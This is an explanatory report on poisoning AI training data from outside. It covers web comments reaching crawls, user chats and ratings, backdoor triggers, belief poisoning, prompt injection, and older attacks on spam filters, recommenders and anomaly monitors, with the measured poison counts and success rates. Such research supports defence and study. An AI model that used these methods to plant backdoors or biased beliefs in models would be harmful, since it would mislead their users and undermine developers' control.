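# Data poisoning of AI training sets by outsiders: tainted sources, user prompts and ratings, and gradual poisoning of models that keep learning

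## How a model's training data can be reached from outside

Data poisoning means placing material in a model's training data to change what the trained model does. A poisoned model might repeat a falsehood, favour one company's products, or misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses the term when an attacker inserts or alters training examples, and "model poisoning" when the attacker controls the model itself. Tampering directly with a company's model usually requires breaking in or working there, but an outsider may need only an internet connection to add to its training data, because language models learn largely from text that other people put online, and some of that text is on pages that anyone can add to.

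### From web page to chatbot

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the actual next token a little more likely. After trillions of tokens, the model has picked up grammar, facts, opinions and whatever else the text contained, and no step in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true.

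Most developers keep the details of their training data private, but the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, publishes them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage of building one family of its models. The raw material is mostly a web crawl, collected by a program that follows links from page to page and stores a copy of each. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of such copies that many developers use. Site owners supply the pages, but commenters, forum users and wiki editors write parts of them, and anyone can set up a site. The data also includes public code from the hosting service GitHub, where anyone can upload code.

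Developers next curate the data, which means they extract, filter, deduplicate and rewrite it before training. Software pulls the readable text out of each page and drops menus and other clutter. For Olmo 3, deduplication then cut the web collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion, and most of the documents removed were exact copies. A classifier sorted the remainder into 24 topics and scored each document for quality. In an example from Ettinger and colleagues, the developers discard the worst-scoring 40% of a topic and repeat the best 5% seven times. Outsiders cannot alter the data at this stage because the developer runs it alone, but the quality scores can determine whether a poisoned page is discarded or shown to the model several times.

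The resulting data, up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3, is used for pretraining, the first and largest training stage. A much shorter stage called midtraining follows, on about 100 billion tokens chosen to build particular skills. The midtraining mix also contains public contributions in altered form. Question-and-answer sets generated from Reddit make up 5.9% of it, and sets built from Wikipedia another 3%.

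At this point the model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. The later stages that turn it into a good one are called post-training. Developers first fine-tune the model on prompts paired with good answers, written by employees, contractors or other AI models. To tamper with these examples, an outsider would have to get hired or contribute to a public dataset that the developer later uses. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that adversaries could infiltrate the contractors, though they add that the practicality of this has been studied less than that of poisoning web data.

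Preference tuning trains the model to give more answers like those people rated well and fewer like those they rated badly. The raters are often paid strangers. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (the technical and safety document that accompanies the release), Anthropic says it engages crowd workers through outside platforms for jobs that include "preference selection". Post-training often ends with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards the attempts that score well.

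After a model is released, its users can also supply training data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers the model Claude Opus 5, says that the company may train on a user's chats and coding sessions if the user allows it or sends feedback, for instance with the thumbs buttons. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a similar policy for ChatGPT and the coding product Codex, subject to users' privacy settings and opt-outs. Anyone with an account can therefore write text that might end up in a later model's training data. Researchers have already changed models using only prompts and ratings.

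The EU's AI Act requires these summaries, which follow the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). They show that commercial developers use much the same kinds of material as the Olmo team. OpenAI lists its sources as Common Crawl, its own crawler GPTBot, business partners, vendors, users and the output of its earlier models, and reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text in all. Google (2026) says the crawled data for its Gemini models includes a broad range of publicly available material, such as educational, government, legal and research websites.

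The public record confirms that Common Crawl and user chats go into training data, but an attacker can't learn from it which pages or chats were included. In their public summaries, OpenAI and Anthropic describe the kinds of site they crawl but don't list the sites. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a review by a research group in Dublin, gave most of the summaries a C for transparency.

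### What attackers want, and how to count poison

Belief poisoning changes what a model says about a subject to everyone who asks, without any special cue. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested this by trying to make models prefer Citroën to Renault, Boeing to Airbus and Pfizer to Moderna. Such an attack targets the model's users, who get the attacker's view from a source they may take to be neutral.

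A backdoor is behaviour learned in training that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present. Souly and colleagues, for example, trained models that wrote gibberish after a set phrase and otherwise behaved normally. Testers tend to miss backdoors because the model seems ordinary to anyone who doesn't know the trigger. Somebody usually has to put the trigger into the finished model's input, so NIST, writing about predictive AI systems, describes backdoors as the only attacks that require control of both the training data and the later input. However, attackers no longer always need to do anything after training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, also study triggers that arise on the victim's own machine during ordinary work, such as a company's name in a file path.

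The remaining aim is to make the model worse at everything, or at least at many things. NIST classes this general degradation as an attack on availability and cites poisoning work against older, simpler kinds of model. It is probably the hardest aim to hide, because developers run broad tests before release. The categories can overlap, as with the gibberish backdoor, which degrades the model's output only when triggered.

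Researchers measure the amount of poisoned training data in two ways. The poison count is the number of poisoned examples, and the poison rate is their share of the data. If an attacker gets 20 poisoned documents into a collection of one million, the count is 20 and the rate is 0.002%. If the collection then grows to ten million documents and the attacker adds nothing, the count stays at 20 but the rate falls to 0.0002%.

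Counting tokens instead of documents may give a quite different poisoning rate. Graf and colleagues planted comments averaging 37.5 words, so a long page could count as one poisoned document even though nearly all of its text was clean.

It matters a great deal to an outsider whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. Hu and colleagues allow their attacker at most 0.1% of the pretraining tokens. In a collection of 10 trillion tokens, that limit would be 10 billion tokens, or about six million documents of the average length that Souly and colleagues used. That is too many for nearly anyone working by hand. But Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough for a simple backdoor at every model size they tried.

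### How much access an attacker has

Much of the research on poisoning assumes that the attacker has far more access than a web browser provides. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) complained that a vast literature presumed the attacker could modify the training set, then asked what harm would follow or how to defend against it. These studies did not address how the attacker would get the poisoned material into the training set.

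An attacker's access is separate from the attacker's knowledge. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) group attackers on fine-tuning by their access. Some can add samples to the training data. Others can edit the weights or publish a tampered adapter (a small add-on file that alters a model) for others to download. Some can only upload data to a company's fine-tuning service and observe the outputs.

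NIST sorts attackers by knowledge instead. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send the model queries. Gray-box attackers fall in between. An attacker can know a great deal and still have very limited means of attack. *TraceGuard* (2026), a proposal for filtering image-and-text data, assumes an attacker who knows the victim model's exact architecture, its training objective, its data sources and full details of the filter, but who can act only through the training data.

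The more an attacker knows about a model, the more precisely they can poison its training data. Someone with a copy of the weights can compute gradients, which show how a small change to a training example would shift the model's behaviour, and use them to adjust the example until it does the most damage. Someone who can edit the dataset can decide how many poisoned examples go in and make sure they stay. Researchers sensibly assume attackers like these to test a defence against the worst case, but the resulting success rates are a poor guide to what an outsider who can only publish a blog could do.

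In the rest of this report, a "black-box attacker" is someone who has no access to the model's weights, code, training recipe or dataset and acts only through public channels. Hu and colleagues assume an attacker of this kind. Graf and colleagues do too, except that theirs can also test planted text on the filtering tools that open projects release. The attacker in the work of Carlini and colleagues can instead use the list of web addresses that some datasets publish in place of the content itself.

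### Three conditions for an attack from outside

A black-box attacker needs no access because the developer collects the material. A crawler downloads the page, curation software cleans it, and the model trains on what is left. The attacker does not control these steps, and succeeds only if the material reaches the dataset, survives curation, and changes how the model answers ordinary questions.

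Graf and colleagues studied how comments left under web pages could reach a training set. They simulated the attack on stored copies of pages and posted nothing on real sites. A comment needs a page that accepts it, and they detected comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages sampled from Common Crawl. The crawler must also be able to see the text. Anthropic says that it does not access pages that require a password, a sign-in or a CAPTCHA, so its crawler would miss a post in a closed group. Advertisements don't work as a route either, because the browser loads them after the page itself, so their text is missing from the copies that Common Crawl stores.

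Curation removed most of what was left. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and filters for format, language and quality then let through only 5.5% of the pages that carried them. Multiplying the three figures gives the chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page ends in the training data:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

Graf and colleagues compare this with Wikipedia, which supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's pretraining collection. The comparison is generous to the attacker because it assumes a planted comment on every archived page where they detected comments, and they acknowledge that some sites may have defences against bots that a stored page does not reveal. The filters would have rejected most of the lost pages even without the planted comments, since pages with only their natural comments survived just slightly more often, at 7.2%.

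The last condition is that the model must learn the planted claim in one form during pretraining and reproduce it in another, after post-training has changed how it answers. Graf and colleagues pretrained small models with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, then checked which of two rival companies each model favoured. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the planted company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model of the same size. Fine-tuning on clean examples removed nearly all of the effect, leaving figures of 54.0% and 51.3%. With only 20 held-out questions for each pair of companies, a gap that small could be chance. These models are tiny by 2026 standards, though, and a mild preference between car makers may be easier to remove than a backdoor.

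The attacker also has to work slowly and without seeing what happens to the planted data. OpenAI's crawled data for GPT-6 Astra runs to about May 2026, and the company put the model on the EU market on 3 September. Someone who planted a page that spring had to wait until the autumn to question the finished model and, if the attack had failed, could only guess which condition had not been met.

### Poisoning, prompt injection and false search results

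Finished models also read untrusted text, and people often call the resulting problems "poisoning". Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that a finished model reads, such as a command on a web page to ignore the user. NIST attributes this weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. Search contamination happens without such instructions, when a chatbot looks something up on the web while answering and repeats false information from a page it finds.

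False pages that a model finds by searching, and instructions injected into pages it reads, don't change the model's weights, so Li and colleagues leave such attacks out of their survey. If someone takes a false page down, later searches should stop finding it, and an injected instruction has no effect on a model that never reads the page. But a falsehood in the weights remains after every copy of the page is gone, and comes up even when the model has no web access. The developer may have to retrain the model to remove it.

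In practice, data poisoning and prompt injection can overlap. A chatbot may find a false page through live search, and a crawler may later collect the same page to train a new model. A backdoor planted during training can also be triggered by a web page that an assistant reads, as in one of the set-ups that Hu and colleagues tested, so the attack looks like prompt injection when it happens. When a chatbot with web access repeats a false claim, it is impossible to tell from the answer alone whether the claim came from the model's weights or from a page the chatbot had just read. The simplest check is to ask again with search switched off.

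## Spam filters, recommender systems and early chatbots that learned from users, 2004 to 2018

Data poisoning is older than language models. By the early 2000s, shopping sites, spam filters and network monitors were learning from data sent by strangers, and they had to keep learning because tastes, spam and traffic change. Researchers began to study what would happen if some of that data was deliberately misleading, and the systems were simple enough for them to get fairly exact answers. They could retrain a spam filter repeatedly with a few messages changed, and for one kind of network monitor, two researchers proved how far an attacker could distort what it learned.

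Most attackers in this work could do little more than send in new data. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) gives the example of malware detectors, whose training samples often come from public websites and decoy computers where attackers can place their own.

### Fake ratings

A recommender system uses people's past ratings to predict what each of them will like. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, tested how easily fake users could corrupt one. They belonged to the University of Minnesota group that runs the film site MovieLens. One long-standing user of the site was sure that people were planting ratings for new films, so Lam and Riedl looked for signs of this and found none. But by then Amazon had found abuse of its own recommenders at least twice, and some eBay users were buying good feedback from other members.

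The experiments used about a million real one-to-five-star ratings that 7,463 people had given to 3,404 films. Lam and Riedl added 25, 50 or 100 fake users. They assumed that the attacker couldn't see anyone's individual ratings but could see each film's average, which some sites publish. In the stronger version of the attack, each fake user gave five stars to 22 target films and rated every other film close to its average.

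MovieLens had for several years used an algorithm that looks for people with similar taste. To predict how someone will rate a film, it finds the 20 people who have rated that film and whose other ratings agree best with the user's own. It then calculates:

predicted rating = user's own average + weighted average of (neighbour's rating of the film − neighbour's own average)

The algorithm gives closer matches more weight. Fake users who rate everything near the average agree a little with almost everybody. They have also rated every film that any real user has rated, which helps them because the algorithm discounts matches based on only a few shared films. They become "neighbours" of many real people, and their five-star ratings go into the predictions for those people.

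With 100 fake users, the predicted ratings of the target films rose by 1.3 points on average. Lam and Riedl also counted the target films in the top 40 places on each user's list, since half of all MovieLens searches ended within the first 40 results. The average count rose from 0.57 before the attack to about 11.5 afterwards, and even 25 fake users raised it to about eight.

A second algorithm, which looks for similar films instead of similar people, was much harder to manipulate. Even after the strongest attempt to promote the target films, they took less than one of the 40 places on average. Lam and Riedl advised operators to prefer this algorithm. But when a cruder set of fake users gave the target films the lowest possible rating, the algorithm recommended those films several times more often than before, which Lam and Riedl couldn't explain. An attacker who couldn't see other people's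 recommendations might never have learned that the attack was backfiring.

The operator might not have noticed the attacks either, because the standard measure of quality was the average gap between predicted and actual ratings, and no attack widened it by more than 0.023 points. Lam and Riedl thought a watchful operator might catch some attacks this way but would miss subtler ones. However, each fake account had rated the entire catalogue, so one hundred of them made up 1.3% of the users but supplied about a quarter of all the ratings. Lam and Riedl acknowledged that an operator could have found them simply by looking for users with an implausible number of ratings.

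New and obscure films were the easiest to promote with the first algorithm, because they had few honest ratings to outweigh the fake ones. Lam and Riedl suggested giving such films initial ratings from professional critics or trusted volunteers. They also worried that honest users might reinforce a successful attack, because in an earlier experiment by Cosley, Lam and others, people who saw a manipulated prediction tended to shift their own rating towards it.

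### Spam that makes a filter block real mail

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked a spam filter's training to make it block legitimate mail. Most spammers instead disguise their messages to get past a filter that is already trained. A company bidding for a contract might use the attack to send its rivals' bids to the customer's junk folder. An ordinary spammer could also gain, since a person whose filter keeps hiding real messages will probably switch it off.

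Their target was SpamBayes, a free filter that people had downloaded more than 700,000 times. It gives each word a score based on how often the word has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. If a word has rarely appeared, its score stays close to a preset starting value. For each new message, the filter combines the scores of the most telling words and labels the message spam, legitimate or unsure.

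The attacker sends spam full of words that also occur in ordinary mail. The recipient correctly marks it as spam, and the filter gives those words higher spam scores when it is next retrained. It then classifies harmless messages as spam if they contain enough of those words. Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker could write the body of an email but not choose its headers, and that the attack messages would always be labeled as spam in the filter's training data.

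They also worked out that the ideal attack message would contain every word the victim might receive. In SpamBayes, adding a word to an attack message doesn't change any other word's score and never lowers the expected spam score of future mail. Nelson and colleagues approximated the ideal message with an English dictionary of 98,568 words, then with the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, which added slang and common misspellings. With a training set of 10,000 real emails, adding 101 attack messages built from the Usenet list, about 1% of the total, made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. *Secure Learning and Learning for Security*, a later dissertation by Rubinstein, one of the team, gives the figure for a 1% attack as 40%.

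The 1% figure understates the size of the attack, because every attack message contained a whole word list. When attack messages made up 2% of the mail, the Usenet version of the attack contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the genuine training mail, so the poison rate by tokens was about 86%. Nelson and colleagues reported this and acknowledged that an attack with fewer tokens would probably be harder to detect.

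A narrower attack, meant to block one particular message such as a rival's bid, needed much less text. Attackers could guess some of the message's words and send spam containing them. Nelson and colleagues tried this on 20 target emails, using 300 attack messages against a mailbox of 5,000. Guessing 30% of each target's words was enough to change how the filter classified 60% of the targets.

They then tested a defence that measures the harm each message does before allowing it into the training set. The operator trains one small filter with the message and another without it, then compares how many legitimate emails each classifies correctly on a test set of 50. Adding a dictionary message reduced that number by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam never reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between the two figures caught every dictionary message and wrongly rejected none of the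 120 ordinary spam messages.

This defence failed against the narrow attack, which targeted an email that hadn't arrived yet, so the harm didn't show up on the test set.

Nelson and colleagues also let the filter reset its score cut-offs for labelling a message spam or legitimate. If poisoning raises the scores of all mail, spam should still score higher than legitimate mail, and new cut-offs might separate the two again. With this change, the filter never labelled legitimate mail as spam. But it labelled almost all spam "unsure", even at 1% poisoning, which left the user to sort it by hand.

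### The boiling frog

Gradual poisoning spreads harmful data over many small contributions that each look normal, whereas a dictionary attack delivers it all at once. Some of the Berkeley researchers who ran the spam study tested gradual poisoning on a network monitor that relearned every week what normal traffic looked like.

The monitor was meant to spot denial-of-service attacks, in which someone floods a target with traffic until it stops responding. It used principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in data. On a large network, traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so a few patterns describe most of it. The monitor learned four patterns from past traffic and raised an alarm when too much of the current traffic didn't fit them.

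Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, ran the attack on data from Abilene, a research network with 12 main nodes. Their attacker had taken over one node and planned to send a flood along a particular route. In the week before, the attacker sent varying amounts of meaningless traffic along that route. Because PCA models the patterns with the greatest variation, it treated these fluctuations as normal, and the flood no longer stood out. The monitor missed 4% of floods without poisoning and 24% when the attacker increased traffic on the poisoned links by 10%.

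Rubinstein and colleagues named the slower version "Boiling Frog", after the story of a frog that stays in a pot because the water heats gradually. The attacker adds a little extra traffic at first and more each week. Each time the detector is retrained, it learns to treat the previous week's additions as normal, so it tolerates a further increase. Raising the volume by 5% a week for three weeks gave the attacker a 50% chance of escaping detection.

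This attacker needed more access than someone who can only send email or rate films, because taking over a node means breaking into part of the network. The more effective attack also used information about how much traffic was passing through that node. Rubinstein and colleagues tried letting the monitor learn more than four patterns, but found that this gave no useful protection.

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) proposed a better defence based on robust statistics, which a minority of extreme values can't move very far. The median is the simplest example. If one reading in nine jumps from 10 to 1,000, the mean rises by 110, while the median barely changes. The paper's monitor, ANTIDOTE, looks for patterns using a measure of spread based on medians and also sets the alarm threshold differently. Poisoning had little effect on what it learned. This protection depends on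 most of the readings being genuine, because an attacker who can alter more than half of them can move the median too.

### How many points it takes to move a model

The Boiling Frog experiments showed that poisoning gradually could help an attacker on one network, but they didn't give a general rule for how much poisoned data it takes to shift a detector by a given amount. *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) derived such a rule for a simpler detector, and *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) extended the proofs.

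Their monitor turns each request to a web server into a point in space, so that similar requests lie close together. It calculates the mean of n normal points, accepts any new request within a distance r of that mean, and raises an alarm for anything farther away. To keep up with changing traffic, the monitor updates the mean using only the points it accepts. The radius r stays fixed.

Suppose an attacker wants the monitor to accept a malicious request that lies outside this radius. The attacker first sends a harmless request at the edge of the accepted region, on the side nearest the malicious one. The monitor accepts it, and the mean moves slightly in that direction. The accepted region moves with the mean, so the next harmless request can go a little farther out. After enough of these requests, the malicious one falls inside the region. Kloft and Laskov proved that placing each harmless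 request at the edge in this way moves the mean as fast as possible.

The number of points needed depends on what the monitor does with old data. If it keeps everything, the first attack point is one of n + 1 points and moves the mean by r/(n + 1). The second moves it by r/(n + 2), and each later point counts for a little less. After m attack points, the mean has moved a distance

D = r × [1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + m)] ≤ r ln(1 + m/n).

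Solving for m shows that the attacker needs at least n(exp(D/r) − 1) points to move the mean by D. This number grows exponentially with D because each point the attacker adds enlarges the data set, which reduces the influence of the next point.

If the monitor instead keeps only n points' worth of data, each new point has to replace something. In the version that is easiest to analyse, it replaces an average old point, which amounts to taking out a copy of the current mean. Every attack point then moves the mean by r/n, no matter how many came before it, and moving the mean by D takes only nD/r points. With n = 1,000, the numbers are:

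| Distance to move the mean | Points needed if the monitor keeps all data | Points needed if each new point replaces an average old one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18r | 197 | 180 |
| r | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2r | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 4r | 53,598 | 4,000 |

When the monitor forgets old data, an attacker needs far fewer points to shift it a long way. Kloft and Laskov still thought that keeping everything was a poor answer, because a monitor weighed down by years of old data can't adapt when honest traffic changes, which is why it was retrained at all. They suggested a larger n as a compromise. Doubling n doubles the number of points an attacker needs but also slows the monitor's response to changes in honest traffic.

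Keeping all the data hardly helps against a short move, as the top row of the table shows, and a short move may be all the attacker needs in practice. Kloft and Laskov found that 20 known exploits lay between 0.058r and 0.179r outside the accepted region of a monitor trained on real web traffic from a Fraunhofer research institute in Germany. At those distances, an attacker needs almost the same number of attack points against either kind of monitor.

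They also tested other rules for deleting old points. Deleting a random point has the same effect, on average, as deleting one at the mean. They expected more from a rule that deletes the old point most similar to the new one, since this should preserve the variety in the data. In simulations the mean still moved at a steady rate, and in data with many dimensions it moved even faster than under the simpler rule. On the real web traffic, the attack succeeded after replacing 2% to 35% of the training points.

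### The effect of honest traffic

The calculation so far is for an attacker who controls all the incoming data. Usually, honest people are also using the system, and their data pulls the mean back.

Suppose the attacker supplies a share v of the accepted points and honest users supply the rest. An attack point moves the mean forward by r/n. An honest point, on average, pulls it back by D/n, where D is the distance the mean has already travelled, because honest traffic is still centred on the starting position. The farther the mean has moved, the stronger the pull. The two effects balance when vr = (1 − v)D, so the drift levels off at

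D = rv/(1 − v).

The limit is about 0.053r when the attacker supplies 5% of accepted traffic (v = 5%) and 0.25r at 20%. Moving the mean by a full radius takes half of all accepted traffic. If the malicious request lies beyond the limit, more time won't help the attacker. The mean approaches the limit fairly quickly. With v = 5%, it covers about 94% of the distance by the time the monitor has taken in 3n points, honest and poisoned together.

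Rearranged, the formula shows that an attacker needs a share of D/(r + D) of the traffic to move the mean by D. For the 20 exploits, that share ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. Kloft and Laskov checked this by simulating an attack with the exploit farthest out, for which the formula gave a minimum of 15.2%. The attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. Supplying that much traffic could be hard on a busy site, but a single person with a script might manage it on a quiet one.

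This limit depends on the monitor starting from clean data, honest traffic staying centred on the same place, and the attacker's share staying fixed. If honest traffic is drifting, the attacker may be able to push in the same direction with less resistance. A real attacker might also increase their share by buying more accounts. However, Kloft and Laskov favoured the attacker by assuming that they knew the algorithm and the exact position of the mean at every step. An attacker without this knowledge would place many points badly and make slower progress.

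Their simplest proof also assumes that the monitor keeps accepting all honest traffic. In reality, some honest requests fall outside the accepted region as it moves. The monitor then stops learning from them, so the attacker's share of the accepted data grows and the drift speeds up. Those rejected requests are false alarms, which an operator can count, so Kloft and Laskov proposed stopping the updates, or returning to a safe earlier version, whenever false alarms exceed a set limit. In their tests, a limit of 0.5% was high enough not to disrupt normal operation. With that limit and an attacker supplying 5% of the traffic, the mean can drift by at most about 0.058r on average, slightly more than the 0.053r in the simpler calculation.

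When honest traffic is mixed with the attack, a monitor that keeps all its data drifts toward the same limit, rv/(1 − v), as one that forgets, because the balance between attack points and honest points is the same. It drifts more slowly, but if the attacker gives up after a small drift, it also recovers more slowly. A forgetting monitor with n = 1,000 needs about 700 honest points to halve the drift, while a monitor that has kept 10,000 points needs another 10,000. Either monitor can recover only if it still accepts honest traffic. Once the mean has moved by 2r, every honest request near the old mean falls outside the accepted region, so the monitor can't use those requests to move the mean back.

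The formulas don't apply directly to language models, even those that developers now retrain on user data, because training a language model involves much more than averaging points. The idea of an opposing pull may still be useful. Honest data contains plenty of text about well-known companies, which should work against an attempt to change what a model says about them, but almost nothing about an invented trigger phrase. This may partly explain why Souly and colleagues didn't need more poisoned documents as the amount of clean text grew.

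### Tay

The best-known story of users corrupting an AI system is about Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter and other messaging services on 23 March 2016. Microsoft aimed it at young Americans and said it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Within a day it was posting racist abuse and praise for Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline. Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by a small group of people who had exploited a vulnerability, which he didn't identify.

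Much of Tay's worst output wasn't learned, although people often describe the incident as data poisoning. Users discovered that Tay would repeat text when asked, and many of the most notorious screenshots show it doing so. Repeating text on request requires no training. Tay would have produced the same posts in its first minute online, so they aren't evidence of whether the underlying model had changed.

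Tay also gave some offensive replies without being asked to repeat anything. Asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it answered with a remark about Gervais learning totalitarianism from Hitler. It may have picked this up from earlier conversations, or assembled it from the public text Microsoft used to build it or from something in the same exchange. Microsoft didn't publish Tay's logs or explain how its conversations fed back into the model, so outsiders can't tell how much of its output was learned from users. If new users had asked the same ordinary question on the first morning and again that night, and the answer had changed from normal to offensive, that would be evidence of poisoning. The screenshot collections weren't made to test this, and most leave out what the user had said just before.

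### False reports to Gmail

The attacks on Gmail's spam filter were more clearly aimed at training data, although they attracted much less attention. Gmail users can report a message as spam or mark one in the spam folder as legitimate, and Google uses these reports to improve its classifier. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in 2018 that some of the most advanced spammer groups were regularly reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Bursztein counted at least four large attempts to skew the classifier between late November 2017 and early 2018.

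The spammers were trying to get junk into the inbox, the opposite of what the SpamBayes attack achieved. They used false labels, which Nelson and colleagues had ruled out for their attacker. They needed only Gmail accounts, but a great many of them. Bursztein didn't report whether, or how far, the classifier moved, so the episode shows that criminals considered the method worth repeated effort but not that it worked.

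Bursztein recommended preventing any small group of users or internet addresses from supplying a large part of the training data. In Kloft and Laskov's formula, this would keep v low, provided the operator can tell when one person controls many accounts. Bursztein also advised testing every retrained classifier on a fixed set of examples before releasing it. A fixed set matters most against gradual poisoning, because if an operator compares each new version only with the previous week's, every change may look acceptable while the total change keeps growing.

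## Poisoned examples in fine-tuning and preference data, 2020 to 2024

SpamBayes scored each word separately, so an attacker who wanted to block ordinary mail had to send emails containing a whole dictionary of words. Language models also learn how words go together, which suggested that a few dozen well-chosen sentences might change how a model treats one name or phrase. From 2020 to 2024, researchers tested this by poisoning the examples and ratings used to fine-tune pretrained models.

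Most of these studies put poisoned examples directly into the dataset. The models they used were small by the standards of late 2026, and developers have since changed their training methods. The results are dated, but they show what poisoned examples can do once they are in a dataset and how much an attacker has to know to design them.

### Poison that never names its target

Someone who wants a review classifier to favour a film can add mislabelled reviews that name the film to its training data. But anyone who notices the effect can search the data for the title and delete those reviews. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) looked for poisoned examples that would work without containing any part of the target phrase, such as the film's title.

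The researchers first attacked a model that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They wanted it to label any sentence containing the title of a certain James Bond film as positive. They started with negative sentences about the film, labelled them positive, and replaced one token at a time until nothing of the title was left. Choosing replacements that kept the harmful effect was difficult, because doing so exactly would require training a complete model for each candidate sentence, which would take far too long.

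Wallace and colleagues approximated the full training run with a single step. If θ stands for the model's weights, one step of training on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples gives new weights

θ′ = θ − η × (gradient of the training error),

where η sets the size of the step. They measured how far a model with weights θ′ was from making the mistake they wanted. They then calculated which change of token in the poisoned sentence would bring it closest, made that change, and repeated the process.

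An attacker who can't see the victim's weights has to do this on a stand-in, a similar model that the attacker controls. Wallace and colleagues used several stand-ins with different random starting points and stopped their training at different stages, so that the poison wouldn't depend on any one model's quirks. They then tested the finished examples on newly trained models whose weights they hadn't used in the calculation.

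Adding 50 of these examples to 67,439 genuine ones, a poison rate of 0.07%, made a fresh copy of RoBERTa (a 2019 language model) label 49% of negative test sentences about the film as positive. Its accuracy on other reviews fell by no more than 0.1 percentage points. Fifty examples that openly named the film raised the share of negative sentences about it labeled positive to 100%.

The pattern was similar on two harder tasks. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on about 50,000 Reddit comments and tried to make it write unfavourably about a popular phone. With 150 concealed examples, nearly 20% of its passages about the phone were negative. They also tried to make a German-to-English model trained on 160,239 sentence pairs mistranslate iced coffee as hot coffee. The concealed examples for this task could contain the word "coffee" but not "iced" or "hot". With 150 concealed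 examples, the attack succeeded on just over 40% of test sentences, while slightly more than 30 open examples were enough for 100%.

These tests show that concealed poison can work on a model whose weights the attacker has never seen. But the attacker's stand-in models had the same architecture as the victim, and the method mixed the poison with training examples similar to the victim's. Wallace and colleagues thought an attacker could usually guess the architecture, and they didn't test whether the poison transfers to a different one. They acknowledged that needing some knowledge of the dataset and architecture would make real products harder to attack.

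An outsider may not need a stand-in, because its only benefit here was concealment, and unconcealed poison worked better and required no calculation. Concealed examples also tend to read like broken English, so a quality filter might reject them. Wallace and colleagues repeated some examples to reach 150 in the translation test, so a developer who removed duplicates would have weakened the attack.

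They also tried to detect their own poisoned examples, first by ranking 6,970 training examples by how improbable a language model rated the text. The top 622 included only 18 of the 50 poisoned examples, because genuine film reviews contain plenty of odd sentences. Ranking the examples by their similarity to sentences containing the target phrase worked better, placing 42 of the 50 in the top 1,555. However, a defender can do this only after discovering the target phrase.

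Stopping training early also weakened the attack. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary reviews levelled off while the attack was still gaining strength, so a shorter run removed much of the poison's effect with only a small loss of accuracy. But a developer who doesn't know about the attack can't measure its strength, which makes it hard to know when to stop.

### One hundred examples that affected hundreds of tasks

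By 2023, many developers were using instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a single model on hundreds of tasks at once, each written as an instruction with a good answer. Some of the data came from public collections that accepted contributions, and some from people using early versions of the products, so an outsider could plausibly have added poisoned examples.

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, worked with open models of up to 11 billion parameters. About 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a model consistently treat a chosen phrase, such as a politician's name, as good or bad. In another version of the attack, the phrase made the model produce broken output. The damage appeared across hundreds of tasks that had no poisoned examples. To choose the poisoned examples, they used a stand-in that considered only which words a text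 contained and ignored their order, making it much cruder than the one in the 2020 study.

The most important result for an outside attacker is that poisoning spreads to other tasks. Someone who can contribute only to a collection of film reviews, for example, might still affect how the model summarises news about a politician. Instruction tuning is meant to transfer what a model learns on one task to others, so it isn't surprising that the effects of poisoned examples transfer too.

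Wan and colleagues also found that larger models were more vulnerable than smaller ones. Filtering the data or limiting how much the model could learn gave only moderate protection and made the model less accurate on ordinary tasks. They reported the number of poisoned examples. Only later experiments, which varied that number and their share of the dataset separately, showed whether an attacker would need more examples in a larger dataset.

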